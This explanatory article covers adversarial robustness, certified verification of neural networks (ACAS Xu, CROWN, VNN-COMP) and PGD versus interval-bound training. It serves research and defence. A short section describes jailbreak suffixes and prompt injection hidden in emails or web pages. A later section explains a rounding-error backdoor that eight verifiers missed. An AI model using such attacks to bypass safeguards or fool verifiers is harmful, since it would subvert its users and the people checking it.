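# Certified robustness and adversarial training: which reached deployed AI systems, and why

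## What it means to prove or to test that a model resists attack

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when someone alters its input to make it fail. Early work dealt with spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers; work on chatbots came later. Researchers can support a claim that a model is robust in two ways. They can prove mathematically that no attack within a stated limit succeeds, which is called certified robustness. Or they can attack the model themselves, train it on the attacks that worked, and then attack it again. The training step is called adversarial training.

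In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argued for certification but admitted that practitioners had not widely adopted it and were willing to put models open to attack into production. A proof sounds better than a test, but knowing exactly what each one establishes helps explain why practitioners made that choice.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Biggio, Corona and colleagues made such inputs for detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). The detectors counted certain keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. It used the gradient to find the changes that would lower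 the detector's suspicion score fastest. Against a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts and compares the total with a threshold, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign it a label they had chosen. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. A classifier still labeled about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

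### Threat models, balls and certificates

Any claim of robustness is relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and what counts as success. In the PDF case, the attacker could add a limited number of keywords and succeeded if the malware passed as harmless. Biggio and colleagues tested one attacker who knew the detector completely and another who had only 100 sample files, labelled by the detector, and who did almost as well.

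The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, notes from a course at MIT, stress that the right set depends on the problem, and small rotations of an image are one candidate. Most research uses an ℓp ball instead, meaning all inputs within a given distance, the radius ε, of the original. The subscript fixes how one measures distance:

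- ℓ∞ takes the largest change to any single number in the input.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed, whatever the amount.

For an image with 256 brightness levels, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to eight levels.

A model F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A certificate is a proof of this for one input, either absolute or with a stated statistical confidence. A model may be locally robust at one photograph and not at another.

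The radius matters as much as the norm. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of 38% under attack, against 43% for one trained to minimize a provable bound. At 4/255 the adversarially trained network did worse, with an error rate of 68% against 57%. A radius can also be too large to be a reasonable requirement. In a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, they found two images of different signs only 0.07 apart in ℓ∞, on a scale where black to white is 1. Once the radius reaches half that distance, the balls around the two images touch, and no classifier can be both correct and locally robust at both images.

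### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

A classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (x₁, x₂) a score of 2x₁ − x₂. It answers A when the score is above zero and B otherwise. The input (1, 0) scores 2, so the answer is A. How far must an attacker move x₁ and x₂ to change the answer to B?

If neither number can change by more than ε, changing x₁ lowers the score by at most 2ε and changing x₂ lowers it by at most ε. The score therefore cannot fall below 2 − 3ε, which proves that it stays positive for every ε under 2/3.

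The attack subtracts ε from the first number and adds ε to the second, so the score becomes 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε. At ε = 2/3 the input has moved to (1/3, 2/3), the score is zero and the answer is B. The attack first succeeds at the ε where the proof's guarantee ends, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 2/3, which is the original score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Risse and colleagues use the same two steps to prove the general rule for linear classifiers, which is that the radius for an ℓp ball is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the same input, the ℓ2 radius is 2/√5, or about 0.89, and the ℓ1 radius is 1.

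Attacks and proofs usually don't find the exact radius on the first try. An attacker who changes only x₁ has to lower it from 1 to 0, which shows that the ℓ∞ radius is at most 1. Moving both numbers by 0.7 gives (0.3, 0.7), with a score of −0.1, so the radius is at most 0.7. A better search keeps lowering this upper bound towards 2/3. Proofs give lower bounds. A crude proof might treat both weights as if they had the size of the larger, 2. The score could then fall by 4ε, so the proof covers only radii under 1/2. This bound is correct but weaker than necessary, and a more careful calculation raises it to 2/3.

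The attack can change each input less when a model has many inputs than when it has two. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs. They tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel this way by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%.

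### Sound, complete and probabilistic certifiers

Deep networks have no such formula. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes the task as finding the smallest margin, over all inputs in the ball, by which the correct class outscores any other. If that margin is above zero, the model is robust at the input at the ball's center. A certifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a radius and returns yes or no.

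A certifier is sound if it returns yes only when no adversarial example exists within the given radius, and complete if it returns no only when one does. The lazy proof above is sound but incomplete, because it returns no for radius 0.6 even though the score at that radius never drops below 0.2. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a method with the same properties, which is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within the norm bound but may also flag some harmless inputs.

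Researchers accept incomplete certifiers because complete verification of these networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time every known algorithm needs rises steeply as the network grows. Mangal and colleagues cite results from a 2021 verification competition in which leading tools could take up to five minutes per input and still settle at most 80% of cases on a small network. Incomplete certifiers are faster because they approximate, for instance by pushing a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. The looser the approximation, the more often they fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe. Li and colleagues regard this trade-off between scale and tightness as the main obstacle in the field.

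Certificates also differ in reliability. A deterministic certifier never issues a false certificate, but a probabilistic one, which relies on random sampling, may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, typically 0.1% or less. That risk comes from the certifier's own random draws and applies to every input, so an attacker cannot raise it by choosing a particular input.

### The bracket around true robust accuracy

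From single inputs one moves to a test set by counting. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has attacked them. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that no permitted change can spoil. For a large network nobody can usually compute this number, but two others enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

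Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which a certifier has proved that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still gets right after every attack the testers tried. The model's true robust accuracy lies between these two numbers if both refer to the same model, test inputs and perturbation set. With a probabilistic certifier, the lower bound holds only at the stated confidence.

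Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, attacks break 30 of those, and a certifier proves the model robust on 45 of the remaining 60. Its true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. The 15 images that were neither broken nor certified may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, or they may be safe, with the certifier's bounds too loose to prove it.

So a low certified accuracy is poor evidence that a model is weak. Li and colleagues report that complete verification can find high robustness in small networks defended only by strong empirical methods, while most incomplete certifiers cannot. This is one reason researchers train networks to be easier to certify. Certified training minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst inputs an attack can find.

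### Why failed attacks prove so little

Local robustness is a claim about every point in a ball, so one counterexample refutes it. A failed attack rules out only the points it tried. The small classifier from earlier has an adversarial example at radius 0.7, but random changes within the square land in the corner where the answer flips only about once in 784 draws. A tester who made a hundred draws would most likely find no adversarial example.

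This happened to Biggio and colleagues. Their plain gradient attack had little success against neural networks, which made the networks look much more robust than the other detectors. The search stalled because the score of such a network is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, leaving no slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled the search towards the features of legitimate files, far more of the attacks got through the same networks.

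It is therefore important to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Mądry and colleagues warn that attackers have repeatedly broken improvised defences, often very quickly, and they want every proposed defence to face adaptive attackers. Even then, an empirical figure reflects only the best attack available at the time of the test.

Certificates do not become outdated in this way, but people can easily read too much into them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer will not change, but does not show that the answer is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would be certified everywhere. Attacked inputs can be certified too. In the small example, moving (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives a score of −1 and the answer B, and a certifier will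 truthfully confirm that the answer stays B within any radius under 1/3. The true labels in a test set reveal the error, but a deployed system has no such labels. In deployment, the certificate protects the user only if the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius, because the original input would then have received the same answer, and real attackers can make larger changes.

### Attacks on language models, and what counts as deployed

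In work on chatbots and the agents developers build from them, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid. Mangal and colleagues show an early automated case, in which an attack program generated a gibberish-like suffix that helped to break ChatGPT's safeguards. A prompt with such a suffix is an adversarial example in the full sense, but it does not fit neatly into an ℓp ball around the original request.

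In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. Red-teaming is an organized attempt, by people or by other models, to make a system fail before real attackers do. It is an empirical method, so it can show that a weakness exists but not that none remain.

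A defence is deployed when it runs in a product or operational system that people use or depend on, not just in a benchmark or demonstration. A training method is deployed when the weights it produced are serving users. A proof that engineers run once before release is deployed when the network they verified is the one that went into service. A system can also compute a certificate alongside each answer during use, and reject or flag the inputs it cannot certify. Mangal and colleagues note that this typically requires a certifier fast enough to work in real time, which rules out most complete methods.

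## Exact verification of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network

An aircraft manufacturer can verify a network once, before it goes into service, and take days if necessary, so it doesn't need a certifier that works in real time. Large airliners already carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is its next-generation counterpart, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, became the best-known test case for complete verification.

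### What the networks compute

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers worked mainly with a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware. They also explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

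Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Each network has 300 ReLU units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and outputs. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

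Katz and colleagues call the networks an "early prototype" and a potential replacement for the table. Their proofs therefore apply to a candidate design, and they report no aircraft flying with it. The networks have since been used for years as a benchmark. One of the more recent uses is MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for users of its engineering software.

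### What Reluplex proved, and how long it took

Testers ran earlier versions through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but inputs between those encounters remained untested. Reluplex searches a region of inputs for any that violate a stated property. If it shows that none exist, the property holds throughout the region.

ReLU units make the network hard to verify. If the sign of each unit's input were known, the network would be a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could search. But 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Reluplex treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows pairs that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It corrects these pairs one at a time, and splits the problem into a positive and a negative case only after it has corrected the same unit five times. After splitting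 on about 10% of the units, it could often determine the state of all the others from the bounds it had derived.

The researchers checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on just one. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and timed out on 4, with a total running time of about four and a half days. Two more properties require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested, taking about eight hours for one and three and a half hours for the other. Across the ten properties, Reluplex checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5.

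Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 came from a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the property. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had already found it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

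Most of these properties cover a whole region of encounters, so proving one gives a much stronger guarantee than a certificate for a small ball around one input. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points of one network. For one point, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input altered the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove robustness at all inputs at once only for small networks, because that requires verifying two copies of the network side by side.

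The properties cover only the network's advice, so proving them doesn't prove that two aircraft won't collide. The researchers left it to future work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A or B or C".

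The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a network. Let true be 1 and false be 0. For a condition on q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

y is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x, and a final unit adds the y values. With n conditions, the sum reaches n only if the inputs satisfy all of them. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

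Real-valued inputs can also fall between 0 and 1, so the proof must exclude those values. The formula printed in the paper's appendix fails to exclude x = 0.5, where it gives 0, a value the stated range allows. An easy fix is to require x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) to be zero, which on the interval from 0 to 1 happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Exact verification may still be feasible for a particular network of 300 units, and later tools became much faster by computing good bounds before splitting the problem.

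### From intervals to linear bounds

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the bounds work. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

and answers A if the score is above zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both units output 1 and the score is 0.3. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Can the score fall to zero?

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

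1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does x₁ + x₂.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units change nothing, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. The lowest score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1.

A lower bound of −0.1 is too low to prove the property, but no permitted input gives a score that low. The bound combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with h₂ = 1.2, which requires x₁ = 1.1. The interval method does not account for the two units sharing x₁. This looseness also matters when researchers use interval bounds as a training loss.

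CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps a linear formula for each unit instead of two numbers. Here both units are certain to be positive, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. Substituting these into the score gives

score = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂

The x₁ terms cancel. Since x₂ is at most 0.1, the score is at least 0.1, and the network is robust here. The bound is exact because x₂ = 0.1 gives a score of 0.1.

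### Splitting the cases that remain

Linear bounds are not exact when a unit's input could be either positive or negative. For example, if the same network starts at x₁ = 0.14 and x₂ = 0, and each input can change by up to 0.14, then x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both range from −0.14 to 0.42, which includes the bend in the ReLU function at zero.

CROWN encloses the bent function between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the range, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.105. The lower line can pass through zero with any slope from 0 to 1. The best slope here is 0.75, so h₁ ≥ 0.75(x₁ − x₂). Together they give

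score ≥ 0.195 − 1.5x₂ ≥ −0.015

which narrowly fails to prove robustness. Interval bounds would give −0.12.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem at the uncertain unit and bounds each part separately:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, h₂ is 0. The score is h₁ + 0.3, which is at least 0.3.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Using slope 1 for the lower line, h₁ is at least x₁ − x₂, so the score is at least 0.3 − 2x₂, or 0.02.

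Every input falls under one of the two cases, so a single split completes the proof. In a large network, the verifier takes any case it still can't prove and splits it again at another unit. The number of cases can double each time, so the running time can still grow exponentially. Tighter bounds help because they prove a case earlier, which avoids all the further splits it would have needed.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors. It tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, which in the example means searching for the best slope, and uses the conditions from earlier splits when computing them.

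### What verifiers could solve in 2025

Teams that build verifiers compare them every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the sixth edition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

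The organisers used 186 ACAS Xu instances, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the seven tools solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Some of these instances had originally taken days to solve or had never finished.

The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. That percentage flatters the field somewhat, because 1,080 of the instances come from one benchmark with tiny networks of about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the share is 92%. The winner's results on individual benchmarks, including two from the secondary track, vary much more:

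| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers (secondary track) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
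| Traffic-sign classifiers (secondary track) | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 s | 43 of 45 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. For the image classifiers and the transformers, the benchmark's designers had removed the inputs that plain CROWN could already verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. A counterexample also counts as "solved", and all 43 results for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples.

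A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool solved all 18 of its instances, though some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, which reduced their clean accuracy to only around 60% on ten classes. More than a third of their instances still remained unsolved by any tool.

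The sentence classifiers keep the verification problem small in another way. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the sentence from 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the small network, so the proof does not cover the language model.

Still, verifiers have improved so much that the 2021 results Mangal and colleagues cite no longer describe what the best tools can do on small networks. Even the 2025 figures may already understate the best tools, since a seventh edition of the competition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to VNN-COMP's site, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*.

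### Proofs about real numbers, and code that rounds

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. One 2025 competition benchmark contained 50 instances in which the designers had hidden a counterexample, so any reported proof had to be false. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The competition's winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had proposed the benchmark. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

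Even with a checkable proof, a second problem would remain, because verifiers treat real-number arithmetic as exact while computers round. In the usual single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. A verifier that adds in the second order finds that the answer must be 1, but a chip that adds in the first order outputs 0. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes at once.

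Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added units that compute sums like the one above to a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. The network behaves normally in a setting where the sum comes out as expected, but a different result in another setting switches on a backdoor. One such network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

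They then ran eight published verifiers on the altered networks, including two from the CROWN family. All eight missed both the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest backdoor that depended on the order of addition. However, none of the eight computing environments the researchers tried triggered the second backdoor.

In this threat model, the attacker builds the network rather than altering its inputs. An honest developer has no reason to add units that amplify rounding errors, but rounding errors occur in honestly built networks too. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which had not come up in earlier years. They published a second set of scores that tolerates differences of one millionth. Under those scores, 19 of the 190 properties that the tool NNV had claimed to prove on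 the CIFAR-100 networks counted as wrong.

Szász and colleagues describe the conditions for a fix but offer no working one. If the deployed machine always adds in the same order with the same precision, a verifier that follows that order and accounts for the rounding gives bounds that hold. They also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Both remedies suit a dedicated flight computer far better than a data centre, where parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on every run.

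### Aviation as the best case for proofs

Few settings suit proofs better than ACAS Xu. The networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Engineers can write down what the advice should be and compare the networks' advice with the lookup table. An aircraft maker also needs a regulator's approval before it can sell the product.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed a benchmark to the competition. In its description of the benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the company says that regulatory approval of safety-critical functions requires high-assurance design and verification methods. It considers checking a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that the network has no unintended functions. In April 2023, the company and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a joint technical report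 on using formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) for this purpose.

The company's networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Some properties limit how far the estimate may move when a few readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 instances.

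Verifiers can handle networks of this kind, and computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. But neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Katz and colleagues name an approved aircraft system that relies on a proof about a neural network. Collins described its benchmark as a realistic use case for future avionics. The main use is planning maintenance, though the same estimate could inform pilots during flight. A joint report with a regulator shows interest in proofs but does not establish a requirement to supply them.

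The advantages also shrink quickly once a camera replaces the five measurements. Another benchmark contains a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images. The set of all images a camera might see from a given position is hard to specify, so the researchers put a second network in front of the controller to generate an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. This reduces the problem to four inputs, and six of the seven tools solved all 60 instances. But the proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

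## One image classifier trained two ways: against attacks and against provable bounds

For photographs, researchers settle for local robustness because nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a cat in the way that engineers can write down what a collision-avoidance network should advise. They have compared many of their methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. A common threat model allows each value to change by up to 8 brightness levels, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which leaves the picture recognisable to a person.

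For *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary classifier, without any defence, as a baseline. It classified 83% of the test photographs correctly before their attack at this radius, and none correctly after it.

### The min-max objective

Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is large when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause:

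min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause, and training solves the outer minimization to reduce it. If that loss is low enough on an image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, for the same reason that exact verification is hard. Training needs it for every image, over and over, so it has to use a substitute. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe two, one on each side of the true value:

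loss on an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

Adversarial training minimizes the first quantity and certified training minimizes the last. The network with two ReLU units from the previous section shows the difference. An attacker could lower its score from 0.3 to 0.1 at worst, but interval bounds guaranteed only that the score would stay at or above −0.1. With the common loss log(1 + e^(−score)), the worst-case loss is 0.64 and the loss from interval bounds is 0.74. A loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer, so certified training would treat this input as vulnerable even though no allowed attack can make the network misclassify it.

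### The PGD training loop

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10, each round of training goes as follows:

1. **Random start.** Take a batch of training images and shift every colour value by a random amount, up to 8 levels either way.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Run the shifted images forward through the network, then work backward to find how the loss depends on each colour value. Move each value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
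3. **Projection.** If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, put it back at 8.
4. **Repetition.** Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. **Weight update.** Compute the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Suppose a colour value is originally 100, so it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. Three upward steps would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. Seven steps can move a value by 14 levels, nearly the full width of the range.

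Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. The attack adds seven more of each. Gowal and colleagues timed both kinds of training on a small network for handwritten digits, also with seven attack steps. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds without the attack and 8.5 seconds with it.

A trainer could save most of this work by taking a single large step, as in the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, but Mądry and colleagues found that this fails at a radius of 8/255. The single step produces such a limited set of changes that the network overfits to them, and PGD still breaks the network. Later researchers named a version of this problem catastrophic overfitting. According to De Palma and colleagues, accuracy under PGD can quickly drop to about 0% during training while the single-step attack keeps failing, so a trainer who tested only with that attack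 would miss the drop.

Step 5 might not reduce the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which attack is best. Danskin's theorem states that the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for reducing the maximum. But the theorem requires a smooth loss and the true maximum, and PGD training has neither. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

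They also tested the strength of the attack by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Gowal and colleagues found such a point for a small digit classifier. The classifier resisted 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts on an image of an 8, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made it read the image as a 2.

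Mądry's main CIFAR-10 network was a residual network ten times wider than the standard one. Ordinary training gave it 95.2% accuracy on clean images. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Robustness depended heavily on network size. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had made them accurate.

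### Hidden gradients and AutoAttack

PGD can stall in flat regions, as the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues did. Many later defences created such regions, often without their designers realising it. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started.

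In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that offered no proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. Where a step such as rounding blocked the gradient, they ran the real defence forward and used a smooth approximation of it for the backward pass. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients. Gowal and colleagues cited how easily stronger attacks broke defences that hid gradients as a reason to pursue proofs.

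Others responded by standardizing the attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four: two variants of PGD, FAB and the Square Attack. Mangal and colleagues describe it as a widely used benchmark for robust classifiers. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The Square Attack tries random changes and needs no gradients, so hiding gradients doesn't stop it. Designers of a defence can no longer pick a weak attack to test it with. But the four attacks are the same for every defence, and someone who knows a particular defence may still find a stronger attack against it. Accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore still an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

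RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by this accuracy. By 2024, its best entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 exceeded 70%. They used much larger networks than Mądry's and large sets of generated training images.

### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues replaced the attack with interval bound propagation, or IBP. The network processes a box containing every allowed version of the image. If the box entering a linear layer has centre μ and half-width r, the box leaving it has

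μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where W holds the layer's weights, b holds its constants and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU unit simply acts on both ends of its range.

At the end, each of the ten classes has a lowest and a highest possible score. IBP gives the correct class its lowest score and every other class its highest, even if no single image could produce that combination. If the correct class still wins, the image has a certificate. The training loss is

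L = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

The second term serves the same purpose as the attacked image in PGD training. Training directly on this loss was unstable, so the researchers introduced the bounds gradually. They began with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then lowered κ to 1/2 and raised the radius to its target.

The bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. On the small digit network, IBP training took 3.5 seconds per pass through the data, less than half the time of PGD training. Wong and others' method, which uses tighter bounds, took 2 minutes. Computing time therefore does not explain why practitioners would prefer adversarial training to IBP.

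The best CIFAR-10 network from IBP training had an accuracy of 49.5% on clean images and 34.8% under PGD, and a certified accuracy of 32.0%. The researchers computed the certified figure with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. IBP alone certified 31.6% in far less time. Interval bounds are usually much too loose to certify an ordinary network, so the training must have changed this network in a way that made them tight enough.

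### Why certified training over-regularizes

That adaptation also makes networks with certified training less accurate. The formula for r′ counts all the weights as positive, so effects that should cancel add up, like those of x₁ in the two-unit network, and the boxes widen from layer to layer. A network can keep them narrow by using smaller weights or by switching units off, but both leave it less able to represent the differences between a cat and a dog. Regularization is any pressure in training towards simpler functions, and IBP applies too much of it. In the two-unit example, training would change useful weights to reduce a loss of 0.74 that no attacker can cause.

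Researchers were surprised to find that training on tighter bounds, such as those from CROWN, gives worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimize. Gradient descent can minimize a smooth but inaccurate loss more easily than an accurate one with jumps. IBP therefore became the standard choice during training, while verifiers use tighter bounds afterwards.

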